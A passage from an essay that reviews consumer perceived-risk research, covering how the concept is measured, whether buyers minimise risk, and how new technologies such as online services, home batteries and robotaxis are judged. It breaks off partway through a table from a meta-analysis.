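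Bettman compared his ratings of inherent risk with answers to Cunningham's questions. Across all nine products, the ratings correlated 0.45 with danger and −0.37 with certainty, which he took as support for his measure. The support is rather weak, since a correlation of 0.45 means that the two sets of answers share only about a fifth of their variance, though each of Cunningham's questions covers only one part of perceived risk.

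Relying on single questions is part of the problem. Cunningham's index has only one question about danger, so if someone misunderstands it, no other answer can correct the mistake. Deering and Jacoby ask ten questions, and Wilson counts it as an advantage that one misunderstanding matters less. But long questionnaires limit who will answer them. Bettman's took one to two hours, and Wilson was not surprised that Bettman ended up surveying students' wives. Most of the other studies used students.

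Ratings of likelihood and severity also tend to rise together. Someone who is frightened of a product will often rate a bad outcome as both more likely and worse than other people do. Product and sum then put people in almost the same order. If each person gave the same rating for both, the products would be 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 and the sums 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the order would be identical. Researchers cannot tell from such answers which formula people use, or whether they judge likelihood and severity separately at all. This may be one reason why studies have found such small differences between the formulas. The formulas order the two heaters differently only because the man gave the gas heater a low rating for one part and a high rating for the other.

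Researchers often misapply reliability tests to the kinds of loss. The usual test for a set of questions is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people's answers to the questions go together more closely. For k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For six questions with an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 3 / 3.5, or about 0.86. If the average correlation is 0.1, alpha is 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.4, which is too low for the many researchers who want at least 0.7.

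This makes sense if the six questions are six ways of asking the same thing, such as whether a person feels anxious, but not if they ask about six kinds of loss, which need not go together. Someone buying a motorcycle may fear injury and not care what his friends think, while someone buying a loud suit may worry about his friends' opinion and not about injury. A low alpha would then mean only that people worry about different things. A researcher who tried to raise it by dropping the question least related to the others might drop physical loss from a survey about motorcycles.

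Glover and Benbasat (2010), in *A Comprehensive Model of Perceived Risk of E Commerce Transactions*, used formative indicators, which are questions whose answers together make up the thing measured. They identified the events that expose online shoppers to harm and used those events to measure the kinds of risk. A buyer who fears that a thief will steal her card number and one who fears that the parcel will never arrive both perceive risk, but there is no reason to expect the two fears to go together. The main concern with such a measure is that the researcher may have left out an important event, which Cronbach's alpha cannot detect.

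A measure can be reliable without being valid. Wilson worries that people may not notice a risk until the researcher suggests it, and that phrases like "risk of convenience loss" may not mean the same to them as to the researcher. Some scales also come close to measuring how attractive something is. On one scale from management research, seeing more opportunity and more potential for gain counts as seeing less risk. Suppose a savings account is perfectly safe but pays almost nothing, while an investment will probably pay a lot but has a small chance of a loss. Most people would call the investment riskier, but they would also see more opportunity in it, so it could score as less risky on this scale.

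Researchers can also measure perceived risk without asking about likelihood and severity separately, which avoids having to choose between multiplying and adding them. Havlena and DeSarbo (1991), in *On the Measurement of Perceived Consumer Risk*, had students compare sports cars in pairs and estimated from their judgements how much each feature of a car contributed to its perceived risk. But the method still depends on what the students understand by risk, and the comparisons show only which car seems riskier, not whether either seems risky enough to put anyone off.

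### How much of preference it explains

Studies have generally found that people like a product less when they see more risk in it. Bearden and Mason surveyed 105 households in a university community about generic and branded medicines, and measured perceived risk with Peter and Tarpey's score. Perceived risk explained 25 per cent of the variation in the households' preferences.

Explaining 25 per cent of the variance is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5 in size. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the people who see more risk than average would like the product less than average, compared with half if the ratings were unrelated. We should expect perceived risk to matter more for medicines than for most other products, so it may well explain less of the variance for those products.

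A quarter of the variance in preference is quite a lot for a single factor to explain. As Wilson points out, the theory never held that perceived risk was the only influence on preference, and price, taste and habit matter too. Poor measurement also makes relationships look weaker than they are. If the measures of risk and preference each had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.5 would imply a true correlation of about 0.71, and perceived risk would account for about half of the variance.

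Other problems could make the figure too high. People in these surveys usually rate a product's risk and say how much they like it in the same sitting, so liking a brand can make it seem safer, as well as being a result of its seeming safe. Wilson also suspects that journals prefer results that agree with the theory. And a preference for a product doesn't show whether people go on to buy it.

Perceived risk scores predict other ratings of risk much better than they predict what people choose. Stone and Grønhaug's six kinds of loss accounted for nearly all of the variation in overall perceived risk, but both were measured with questions about risk, so the result doesn't show what people will choose.

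Using a correlation also means assuming that each extra bit of perceived risk reduces liking by the same amount. Across 20 types of product, Deering and Jacoby found that people simply liked products less the riskier they seemed. They had suspected that people who seek variety would like moderately risky products best, finding very safe ones boring and very risky ones threatening. Their test was crude, since types of product differ in many ways besides risk. There may also be a threshold, because in Dowling and Richard Staelin's later theory buyers tolerate risk up to an acceptable level. If so, an average over everybody would understate how much perceived risk matters to people who perceive more than they find acceptable.

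Mitchell compared the rival models on five criteria: how well they help researchers understand behaviour, how well they predict it, whether their reliability and validity can be checked, how practical they are, and how usable they are. He judged the basic two-component model still the most useful in general, for both researchers and companies. Because prediction was only one criterion, he could prefer a model that needs two questions to a complicated one that explained a little more. That preference seems right for products like soap or fabric softener.

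For a product that might very rarely kill someone, it is still worth asking how likely harm is and how bad it would be, but combining the answers is a bad idea. Multiplying or adding the man's answers about the gas heater gives a 5 or a 6, which doesn't show that he thinks a leak is very unlikely but would be terrible. Reporting the 1 and the 5 separately keeps that information and takes no extra questions.

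## Do consumers minimise perceived risk?

People tend to like a product less the more risk they see in it, and they do a great deal to reduce risk. But they also keep buying things they consider riskier than the alternatives, which nearly always include buying nothing. The evidence therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, made by some marketing researchers, that consumers minimise perceived risk by choosing whatever seems least risky.

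### From reducing risk to minimising it

Bauer wrote in 1960 that consumers develop decision strategies and ways of reducing risk, which let them act fairly confidently when they know too little to work out the consequences. He did not state that they minimise perceived risk. In his account, a shopper reduces risk so that she can go ahead and buy. If she wanted as little risk as possible, she would often do better to buy nothing, because she cannot be disappointed by a product she has not bought.

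By 1975 researchers were treating minimisation as an established idea. In *A Comparative Analysis of Three Consumer Decisions Strategies* (1975), Peter and Tarpey compared three strategies from the existing literature. A buyer could minimise expected negative utility, which they equated with perceived risk, maximise expected positive utility, which they called perceived return, or maximise the difference between the two, the net perceived return. It seems unclear who first stated the minimising rule, and researchers may have drifted from "reduce" to "minimise" as they summarised one another's work.

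Peter and Tarpey compared how well perceived risk, perceived return and net perceived return accounted for people's preferences between brands. Net perceived return explained more of the variance than either risk or return alone. This early explicit test therefore went against the rule that consumers minimise perceived risk. The evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because a person who likes a brand will probably rate its possible gains highly, which makes any score that includes those ratings better at predicting her preferences. Still, if buyers considered only losses, including gains should have made the predictions worse.

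### Taylor's argument

Taylor's 1974 theory gives a reason why people would want to reduce risk at all. It rests on four premises:

1. People learn the outcome of a choice only later, so every choice involves uncertainty.
2. Uncertainty makes people anxious.
3. Anxiety is unpleasant.
4. People act to get rid of unpleasant feelings, and they get rid of this one by reducing the risk.

People do not always feel uncertain when they choose, even though every choice seems to involve some uncertainty. A woman who buys the same aspirin every month cannot be sure that the next packet is good, but she probably never thinks about it. Taylor's argument holds only if she does, since uncertainty she does not notice would not make her anxious.

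Taylor admitted that the link from uncertainty to anxiety had the weakest support. Hermann and Locander (1977), in *The Effect of Self-Confidence and Anxiety on Risk Reduction Strategies*, tested the role of anxiety using microwave ovens. The ovens were still unusual in American kitchens, and a scare about their radiation had begun in 1973. Zikmund and Scott had found that people rated them the riskiest of the products in their study.

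Hermann and Locander surveyed 365 adults in a suburb of Houston and got 312 usable questionnaires. Respondents imagined needing a microwave oven when the only brands in town were five they knew nothing about. On a seven-point scale from "I would" to "I would not", they rated whether they would consult product tests, friends, advertisements or a salesperson, look at or try the oven themselves, or just pick a brand. They also marked 20 statements about their general anxiety as true or false.

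Anxious people were no more inclined than calm ones to do any of these things. Hermann and Locander took this as a sign that anxiety matters less than Taylor thought. But the 20 statements measured a person's usual level of anxiety, whereas Taylor's premise is about the anxiety that a particular choice causes. Someone who is usually calm can still be nervous about radiation in the kitchen. In the published figures, even the "high anxiety" group gave only four to six anxious answers out of 20, so the study compared calm people with slightly less calm ones. There is still little evidence for Taylor's link, but this study does not refute it.

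People who felt sure of picking the best of the five brands were more inclined to read product tests and to examine the oven themselves. Taylor's argument would lead us to expect the opposite, since unsure people have more to worry about. Oddly, the confident people were also more willing to choose a brand with no information. One explanation is that Hermann and Locander counted people as confident only if they chose the most extreme "I would" on a seven-point scale, and then measured information seeking on the same kind of scale. People who tend to mark the end of a scale would then appear both confident and more inclined towards every option.

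Anxiety is usually unpleasant, but people pay for roller coasters, horror films and parachute jumps. In a study of American skydivers published in 1993, Richard Celsi, Randall Rose and Thomas Leigh found that the thrill mattered most to beginners, while experienced jumpers cared more about skill and the company of other jumpers. The jumpers also took a lot of trouble over safety. A skydiver who checks her parachute twice is reducing her perceived risk, but someone who wanted to minimise it would never take up skydiving. Thrill seeking is therefore strong evidence against the claim that consumers minimise perceived risk, but only weak evidence against the claim that they reduce it.

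People can also get rid of anxiety without doing anything about its cause. A man who finds a lump may put off seeing a doctor because he dreads the diagnosis, and feel better by not thinking about it.

Even if all four of Taylor's premises are true, it follows only that people reduce risk, not that they minimise it. A motorist who fastens her seat belt reduces her risk, but she could reduce it further by not driving. Taylor's argument suggests that people stop short of the minimum. Once the motorist no longer feels anxious, she has no reason to do more, even though she could still have a crash.

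### What people do about risk

Roselius (1971) introduced the term "risk reliever" for anything a buyer or seller uses to reduce risk. He thought a buyer who perceives a risk can make failure less likely or less severe, exchange one kind of loss for another she tolerates better, postpone the purchase, or buy anyway and accept the remaining risk. A strict minimiser would buy anyway only if nothing less risky was available.

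Roselius asked housewives to imagine purchases that might lead to different kinds of loss, and to rate eleven risk relievers for each. They most consistently favoured buying a brand they had used before and buying a major brand, and thought poorly of money-back guarantees. But Hawes and Lumpkin found in 1986 that guarantees were among the most important relievers. *Perceived Risk and Risk Reduction Strategies in Mail-Order versus Retail Store Buying* (Van den Poel and Leunis, 1996) reported the same for Belgium, where good ratings from consumer organisations were also among the most important.

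The disagreement may come from the purchases people had in mind. Roselius asked about losses of time and health as well as money, and a refund restores only the money. Van den Poel and Leunis asked about mail order, where buyers cannot handle the goods first. There, a guarantee lets a buyer try on a coat at home and send it back, which substitutes for trying it on in a shop. So we should not expect a single ranking of risk relievers to hold for all products.

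The Belgian survey is also a good test of the minimising rule. Students interviewed 300 people about buying six kinds of product by post and in a specialist shop, and 282 gave usable answers. Respondents rated the probability and importance of financial loss and of performance loss. Van den Poel and Leunis rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1, multiplied probability by importance for each kind of loss and added the two results, so perceived risk could range from 0 to 2.

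| Product | Perceived risk by mail order | Perceived risk in a specialist shop | Mail-order buyers who had bought it by post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.14 | 0.08 | 67.5% |
| Tablecloths | 0.21 | 0.09 | 20.0% |
| Clothing | 0.44 | 0.16 | 70.4% |
| Refrigerators | 0.52 | 0.19 | 1.9% |
| Stereo equipment | 0.55 | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Sofas | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.9% |

Respondents thought every product was riskier to buy by mail order than in a shop. Clothing seemed nearly three times as risky by post, yet 70 per cent of the mail-order buyers had bought clothes that way. They were not short of shops, since Belgium had more than eleven for every thousand inhabitants. Clothing also seemed about twice as risky to buy by post as tablecloths, but more than three times as many people had bought it that way.

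The risk ratings call for caution because they are averages over everyone, including people who never bought by post and may have seen more risk in it. The questions also covered only money and performance, so a man who orders trousers from a catalogue because he hates being watched in shops may be reducing a social risk that nobody asked him about. But it is hard to believe that this accounts for most of the 70 per cent. Hardly anyone had ordered a refrigerator or a sofa by post, as we would expect if risk mattered, though people rarely buy these things anywhere.

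Cox and Rich found something similar in the early 1960s when they surveyed women about ordering from department stores by telephone. Women who avoided it tended to fear not getting what they wanted. Those who used it reduced the risk, for example by ordering goods they already knew, and more than 90 per cent gave convenience as the main attraction. They accepted some extra risk to save a trip. Relievers like familiar goods and guarantees can therefore lead people to take risks they would otherwise refuse.

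### Whether people who see more risk do more about it

If people act to reduce risk, those who see more risk should do more to reduce it. Arndt tested this with a new brand of coffee, and his study is unusual in recording purchases. He sent a coupon for the coffee to women in a housing complex for married students, and about two weeks later asked them what they had heard about it and from whom. Women who saw a lot of risk were less likely to buy the coffee and more likely to ask others about it. Unfavourable comments reduced buying by about twice as much as favourable comments increased it.

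Women may have sought out opinions that suited what they already meant to do, so Arndt's study cannot prove that the comments changed their minds. Jagdish Sheth and M. Venkatesan avoided part of this problem by running an experiment in which they decided who faced the risk. Each week for five weeks, women at the University of New Hampshire chose a can of hair spray from three brands. One group chose among well-known national brands and the other among brands that few of them had heard of. Of the 80 women assigned to the groups, 65 took part regularly enough to be included in the analysis.

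The women with the unfamiliar brands thought for longer before choosing, and more of them asked friends and family. In both groups, the women deliberated less and sought less information as the weeks went by, and they increasingly chose the same brand again. Repeat choices were slightly less common in the group with unfamiliar brands. Sheth and Venkatesan concluded that perceived risk leads to brand loyalty only if a well-known brand is available.

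That seems plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the two, because Sheth and Venkatesan created the risk by giving women unknown brands, which also took away the reliever that Roselius's housewives later favoured. The lower loyalty is also hard to reconcile with the minimising rule. Once a woman has used an unknown hair spray without mishap, it is her least uncertain choice, and trying another brand only adds risk. Perhaps some women were curious, or thought that finding a better brand was worth the risk of a bad week.

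Surveys of many products support a link between risk and loyalty. Chaudhuri randomly chose 89 products from an official American list of industries and combined the answers from two separate consumer surveys. People were more loyal to brands of products that were important to them, and perceived risk and perceived differences between brands fully accounted for this. They did not account for the loyalty that came from enjoying a product. Using separate surveys prevented one person's mood from affecting all the answers about a product. The results compare products, so they do not show that the individuals who saw the most risk were the most loyal.

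The evidence on information search is weaker than these studies suggest. In a 1985 meta-analysis, Hans Georg Gemünden examined more than 100 findings from earlier studies on whether people search more when they perceive more risk. About half did not support the idea. He pointed out that much of the research concerned inexpensive products, where risk hardly matters. Wilson expected women who perceived more risk to be more open to information, but she did not find this in her two surveys of 50 housewives each. She attributed the result to the low risk in the market she had studied.

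Other risk relievers could also explain the failures. A person who fears a bad purchase may buy the brand her mother uses, which takes no searching. A researcher who counted only the leaflets she read would conclude that she had done nothing to reduce the risk.

### Three rules for one journey

To see how minimising risk differs from other ways of handling it, suppose a woman has a ticket for a concert across town. She can stay at home, drive, or take a self-driving taxi. The self-driving taxi would benefit her most, because she could have a drink and would not have to park, but it also seems the riskiest to her.

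| | Benefit | Perceived risk | Benefit minus half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Robotaxi | 9 | 5 | 6.5 |

The consumer's choice depends on her rule for handling risk, even when the risks she perceives stay the same. If she minimises perceived risk, she stays at home. If she picks the greatest benefit among options with a risk of 3 or less, she drives, because the robotaxi exceeds that limit. If she subtracts half the risk from the benefit, she takes the robotaxi.

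We can't tell from her choice on one evening which rule she follows. Subtracting half the risk was arbitrary, and a more cautious person might subtract all of it or twice the risk. If w is the weight she gives to risk, driving scores 6 − 2w and the robotaxi scores 9 − 5w. The robotaxi scores highest when w is below 1, driving when it is between 1 and 3, and staying at home when it is above 3. A person who weighs benefits against risks can therefore make any of the three choices.

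The rules lead to different choices when the options change. Suppose the robotaxi's benefit rises from 9 to 20 and nothing else changes. The minimiser still stays at home, and the woman with a limit of 3 still drives. But anyone who weighed benefits against risks and used to drive now takes the robotaxi. For example, if w is 2, driving still scores 2, while the robotaxi's score rises from −1 to 10. If instead the robotaxi's perceived risk falls gradually, the woman with the limit keeps driving until it reaches 3, then switches at once.

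Few consumer studies vary benefit and risk separately like this. Researchers more often report a correlation between perceived risk and purchasing. A negative correlation fits all three rules, because under each rule a product that comes to seem riskier either loses buyers or keeps the same number. *Impact of risk perception on customer purchase behavior*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found a negative relationship between perceived risk and purchase behaviour, which was strongest among European consumers. Its strength also varied with the purchase channel and how developed the country was. This is good evidence that perceived risk deters people, but it doesn't show that they minimise it.

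A defender of the minimising rule could object that staying at home also carries risk, since the woman might regret missing the concert. Stone treated the loss from not buying as separate from risk, but we could count every missed benefit as a loss. The best available benefit is 9, so she loses 9 by staying at home, 3 by driving and nothing by taking the robotaxi. Adding half of each option's perceived risk gives total losses of 9, 4 and 2.5, so a consumer who minimises total loss now takes the robotaxi.

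However, these totals are 9 minus the scores in the last column of the table, so the option with the smallest total loss will have the highest score whatever figures we start with. The objection keeps the word "minimise" but makes the rule the same as weighing benefits against risks. Perceived risk has to exclude missed benefits if the minimising rule is to be a separate claim that evidence could count against.

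### Acceptable risk

Dowling and Staelin (1994), in *A Model of Perceived Risk and Intended Risk-Handling Activity*, studied women buying a dress. The more risk a woman saw in the purchase, the more she intended to do about it. This relationship was stronger once the risk exceeded what they call her acceptable level of risk, the most she was willing to accept.

In these results, women intended to do somewhat more as the risk rose even below their acceptable level, so they were not ignoring small risks altogether. Above that level, their intended effort seems to have risen more steeply. But they were not trying to make the risk as low as possible, because then it would have made little difference where their acceptable level lay. Dowling and Staelin measured intentions, and a woman who plans to compare five shops may well stop after two.

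Acceptable risk would help to explain Gemünden's mixed findings. If most people already find the risk of buying fabric softener acceptable, differences in how much risk they see will have little effect on how much they search. But researchers who bring in this explanation afterwards can excuse any missing relationship by deciding that the risk must have been acceptable. To test it properly, they have to ask people how much risk they would accept, then check whether those who see more risk than that behave differently.

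A fixed limit is also too rigid. The woman who refused the robotaxi for a concert might take it if she had to reach a hospital and could not drive. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) objected to a similar limit in regulation, below which risks are considered small enough to disregard. He argued that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits. If people's limits rise when they have more to gain, accepting risk up to a limit comes close to weighing benefits against risks.

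Fischhoff also argued that nobody should decide which risks are acceptable without considering the views of everyone exposed to them. Dowling and Staelin did not need to consider this, because a badly chosen dress harms only its buyer. But the level of risk a passenger accepts does not show what the pedestrians on her route would accept.

A limit on acceptable risk is still a plausible description of how people shop. Weighing benefits against risks requires a number for each option, or at least a feeling that works like one. With a limit, the shopper only has to rule out the options that worry her too much and choose among the rest as she likes. She may do this for a dress but think much harder about a house.

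### Avoiding mistakes

Mitchell thought perceived risk was useful for a different reason. In his view, consumers are more often motivated to avoid mistakes than to maximise utility. Arndt's coffee study fits this, since unfavourable comments had a larger effect than favourable ones. So does the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that people generally feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

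Mitchell's claim probably looks truer for some products than for others. Established brands of washing powder all get clothes clean, so they offer nearly the same benefit and differ mainly in what might go wrong. The brand with the best balance of benefit and risk is then the one with the least risk, so a shopper who maximises utility and one who avoids mistakes buy the same brand. They would choose differently if a product offered more than its rivals but also seemed riskier, as the robotaxi does for the concert-goer.

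Avoiding mistakes is also compatible with maximising expected utility, which allows a person to mind losses much more than she values gains. The buyer of hair dye who rated a good result +3 and ruined hair −12 was already cautious in this way. She declined the dye when she thought the chance of ruined hair was one in four, but she should buy it if the chance is one in fifty. A strict minimiser of risk would refuse the dye even at one in a million, because not buying it carries no risk of ruined hair. Since hair dye sells, very few people who want to colour their hair can be thinking like that.

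## New products whose safety is not yet known

Hair dye, coffee and fabric softener were convenient products for testing ideas about perceived risk, but they also made the subject seem unimportant. Johnson (2004) complained in *Rediscovering Risk* that consumer research had forgotten about risk. In his account, researchers last treated risk systematically as something that drives consumers during the burst of interest that followed Bauer's paper, and afterward mostly used it as one more explanatory variable. The *Journal of Consumer Research* did not have "risk" or "perceived risk" among its keywords.

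Johnson attributed this to researchers mostly studying packaged goods, whose buyers seem to know what they are getting. Orange juice, for example, contains the amount of vitamin C on the label. He thought this view was shortsighted even for groceries. Breakfast cereal may contain genetically modified grain, which some people believe affects the environment. News that a single American cow had mad cow disease made the safety of even a product as familiar as the Big Mac seem uncertain, and it affected both Big Mac orders and the share prices of beef companies.

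New technologies were already reviving the concept among researchers who studied computer systems when Johnson wrote, though Johnson did not predict this. The meta-analysis *Factors Influencing Public Risk Perception of Emerging Technologies* (2023) covers 272 papers published between 2002 and 2022. Each paper relates perceived risk to some other factor, and together they cover just four kinds of technology: genetic modification, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI), and information and communication technology. The buyer of a new technology is again in the position Bauer described, since she cannot predict the consequences of using it.

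### Online services and the technology acceptance model

Featherman and Pavlou combined perceived risk with the most popular theory of why people adopt computer systems in *Predicting E-Services Adoption* (2002). They published a journal version in 2003. At the time, shoppers were reluctant to complete transactions online, mainly because they worried about the risk.

They started from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. It predicts a person's intention to use a system from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much she thinks the system would help with her tasks, and perceived ease of use is how little effort she thinks it would take. Ease of use often affects intention by making the system seem more useful, because a program that is hard to operate is less help.

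The technology acceptance model does not account for possible losses. A bank customer might find online bill payment useful and easy, and still refuse to use it because she fears a thief will empty her account. Featherman and Pavlou therefore added perceived risk, which they split into performance, financial, time, psychological, social and privacy risk. They added privacy risk as a new type because people in a focus group had worried about identity theft. They left out physical risk because people in their pilot test saw no threat to life in paying a bill online.

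Featherman and Pavlou ran two studies with business undergraduates, 214 in the first and 157 in the second. The students read about a bill payment service, tried a demonstration for 25 minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Featherman and Pavlou fitted a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates a network of assumed links between survey constructs. Each link has a weight, which is how many standard deviations the second construct changes when the first rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

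| Assumed link | 214 students | 157 students |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to perceived risk | −0.658 | −0.395 |
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.447 | 0.705 |
| Perceived risk to usefulness | −0.294 | −0.196 |
| Perceived risk to intention | −0.262 | −0.178 |
| Usefulness to intention | 0.557 | 0.523 |

In this model, perceived risk lowers intention both directly and by making the service seem less useful. Its total effect is −0.262 + (−0.294 × 0.557), or about −0.43, in the first group and about −0.28 in the second. Usefulness had a larger effect than risk in both groups.

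The weights do not prove that the links run in the assumed direction, because Featherman and Pavlou did not vary the risk and each student rated everything in one sitting, as in the surveys of brands.

The kinds of risk were also hard to tell apart. In the first group, performance risk and time risk correlated at 0.98, so the students hardly distinguished a service that fails from one that wastes their time. Social risk was so weakly related to the rest that Featherman and Pavlou dropped it. They concluded that financial, privacy and psychological risk act through a combined risk of poor performance and lost time, whereas Stone and Grønhaug had found that the other kinds of risk act through psychological risk. Perhaps bill payment differs from the purchases Stone and Grønhaug studied, but when the kinds of risk overlap this much, several models of how they affect one another may fit the data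 about equally well.

The link from ease of use to perceived risk is probably sensible for bill payment. A clumsy website may well lose a payment, so a smooth trial is some evidence that the service is reliable. Researchers have since combined ease of use and perceived risk in the same way for products that can injure people, including automated vehicles, where a smooth trial is much weaker evidence of safety. A product can be pleasant to operate and still have a rare, deadly fault, so ease of use could make people less worried without making them any safer.

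### When a product could injure someone

Suppose a woman who lives in a block of flats is thinking of buying a new kind of home battery that stores cheap electricity at night. The battery would save her money, but batteries of this kind might very occasionally catch fire. Her decision differs in several ways from a decision to buy hair spray.

Nobody knows the probability of the battery catching fire, so the woman cannot correct her guess by looking it up. The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out that statistics on motor vehicle accidents are plentiful, but that some hazards are too new to have a record. Their examples were nuclear power and research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

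She cannot find out by trying the battery either. If one battery in 10,000 catches fire each year, the probability of a year without a fire is 0.9999. If the battery were ten times as dangerous, the probability would still be 0.999. A year without a fire is almost equally likely in both cases, so she learns almost nothing from it about which is true.

Johnson describes experiments by Elke Weber, Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais, who compared people who were told the probabilities with people who learned them by experience, for example by drawing cards from a deck. People told that an outcome is unlikely usually give it too much weight, but people who learn from experience tend to give it too little. We might therefore expect owners of a new battery to worry less each year, while people who only read about battery fires go on worrying, though neither group would have much evidence about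 the true risk.

Some common risk relievers also stop working, since a refund cannot make up for a fire that destroys the buyer's flat. Buyers have to rely on what other people know. Economists call products whose quality buyers cannot judge for themselves "credence goods". *Perception of new technologies in the food sector* describes food as increasingly a credence good, since even full labelling is little use to shoppers without an expert to interpret it. It concludes that acceptance of new food technology in Switzerland will depend partly on measures that build trust, such as quality control.

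Trust here means willingness to rely on a product, system or company while exposed to possible harm from it. *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce* (Pavlou, 2003) added trust to the technology acceptance model alongside risk. Trust probably matters even more for the battery than for online shopping, because an online shopper at least finds out whether her parcel arrives.

The battery could also kill neighbours who did not buy it. Bauer's theory is about what a consumer's action may do to the consumer, and the usual six kinds of loss are all losses to the buyer. A buyer who fears hurting her neighbours could report that fear only indirectly, as a worry about what people would think of her or as general unease. A survey could therefore find that buyers see little risk in a product that many people would be right to fear.

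The neighbours also have hardly any way to reduce their risk. A buyer can choose a better brand, read the test reports or decide not to buy, but a neighbour can only complain, move out or campaign for a ban. Johnson mentions a milder case, in which safety equipment shifts risk from some people to others. Air bags reduce deaths overall, but put short people at greater risk of injury when they inflate. A tall driver could therefore correctly believe that an air bag makes him safer, while a shorter passenger faces more danger from hers.

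People who never use a product can affect whether it succeeds. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some hazards that experts consider minor cause strong public concern and have large effects on society and the economy. They argued that a full explanation must combine technical estimates of risk with psychology, social processes and culture. If one battery fire made the news and landlords banned the batteries, sales could collapse even if no buyer had changed her mind.

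### Unknown odds

Kahn and Sarin show how unknown probabilities affect the theory of choice. Suppose one used car has a 25 per cent chance of breaking down, and another has a chance somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent. In expected utility theory only the average chance matters, and the second car's average is also 25 per cent if 10 and 40 per cent are equally likely (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25), or if every value in the range is equally likely. Under the theory, a buyer should therefore not pay more for the car with the known figure.

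Many people do not choose this way, as Ellsberg argued with an example of two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. Someone who prefers it in both cases seems to believe that fewer than half of the balls in the second urn are red and also that fewer than half are black. The two beliefs contradict each other, so no single probability fits her choices.

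Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds, is common but far from universal. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found it in 47 per cent of 274 business students in Chicago, while 34 per cent were indifferent and 19 per cent preferred the unknown odds. Kahn and Sarin asked 54 business students how much they would pay for a chance to win 500 dollars by tossing a coin or a thumbtack. Eighteen offered more for the coin, with average offers of 172 dollars for the coin and 60 dollars for the tack. But 21 offered more for the tack, perhaps because some thought they knew how tacks land.

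In a simplified form of Kahn and Sarin's model, a person who may win something acts as if her chance of winning were

average chance − λ × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the chances the consumer considers possible. λ is positive if she dislikes ambiguity, zero if she is indifferent to it and negative if she likes it. A person who finds a bet on drawing a red ball equally good whether 83 of 200 balls are red or the mix is unknown has a λ of about 0.29.

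If every value between 60 and 90 per cent is equally likely, the second car's chance of a year without a breakdown averages 75 per cent, with a spread of about 8.7 percentage points. This person acts as if the chance were 75 − 0.29 × 8.7, or about 72.5 per cent, and so treats the chance of a breakdown as 27.5 per cent. The penalty is small here, but it grows with the width of the range, which may be very wide for a product with no record.

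Kahn and Sarin also tested 60 business students on consumer choices such as radio warranties, restaurants, photo processing and drugs with side effects. The students tended to avoid ambiguity about a loss when the loss was unlikely, but to prefer it when the loss was likely. Perhaps vague odds give hope to people who expect to lose but only alarm people who expect to be fine. A rare fire is an unlikely loss, so we should expect many people to prefer an old product to a new one with the same average risk. This is still a guess for chances of one in several million.

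The two-component model misses all of this, but researchers could fix much of the problem by also asking people how sure they are of their likelihood estimate.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and feelings

While marketing researchers asked about brands, Slovic and his colleagues studied how people judge whole technologies. They asked experts, students and members of two clubs to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily and how well they can control it. The groups gave similar ratings on average. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst end on all the undesirable characteristics, including how involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreadful its risks seemed.

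Characteristics like these tend to go together, and the researchers later reduced them to a few broad dimensions. "Dread risk" covers harm that is catastrophic, fatal and hard to control. "Unknown risk" covers harm that is new, delayed or hard to observe. By 1985, before genetically modified food became controversial, Slovic had found that people rated DNA technology high on unknown risk and moderately high on dread.

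Dread helps explain why people react differently to products that would kill the same number of users. Unfamiliarity resembles ambiguity but differs from it, because a person may know that a hazard is new and its effects slow to appear without thinking about a range of probabilities.

The two traditions also had different aims. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic presented his field as a way to help health and safety regulators anticipate how the public will respond to hazards. His approach therefore applies to neighbours as well as buyers, since both can dread a fire. Bauer's approach is better for studying which person will buy a battery, or whether a well-known brand would persuade her, because average ratings of thirty technologies do not show this.

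At first, neither tradition gave feelings a large part in the judgement itself. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues distinguish an analytic way of understanding risk, based on rules such as probability theory, from a quicker one based on feeling. An insurance study by Johnson and colleagues suggests how far feeling can depart from analysis. People would pay an average of $14.12 for life insurance covering terrorism on a flight to London, but only $12.13 for a policy covering death from any cause. The second policy includes everything in the first and more, but terrorism comes to mind more easily than "any cause".

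People usually think that the more useful a technology is, the less risky it is. In reality, risk and usefulness more often rise together, because few people would put up with a technology that was dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed that people judge both risk and usefulness from their overall feeling about a technology, called affect.

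They tested this in two experiments. In the first, people judged under time pressure, which left less room for analysis, and the inverse relationship became stronger. In the second, people received information meant to make a technology seem better or worse. Information about its benefits changed their judgements of its risks, and vice versa.

The second experiment is a problem for models that treat perceived risk and perceived usefulness as separate causes of intention. Featherman and Pavlou assumed that risk makes a service seem less useful, but liking or disliking the service in general could produce the same correlation. The experiment also complicates the idea that buyers weigh benefits against risks, because a person who likes the battery may see no risk to weigh. The affect heuristic does not rule out weighing, though, especially when people have time and a lot to lose.

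### What the meta-analyses found

For emerging technologies in general, *Factors Influencing Public Risk Perception of Emerging Technologies* combines 449 correlations from more than 40 countries. The last column of the table, calculated from the reported variation between studies, gives the range in which the true correlations of about 95 per cent of comparable studies should fall.

| Factor | Number of correlations | Average correlation with perceived risk | Likely range across studies |
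|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cost | 19 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
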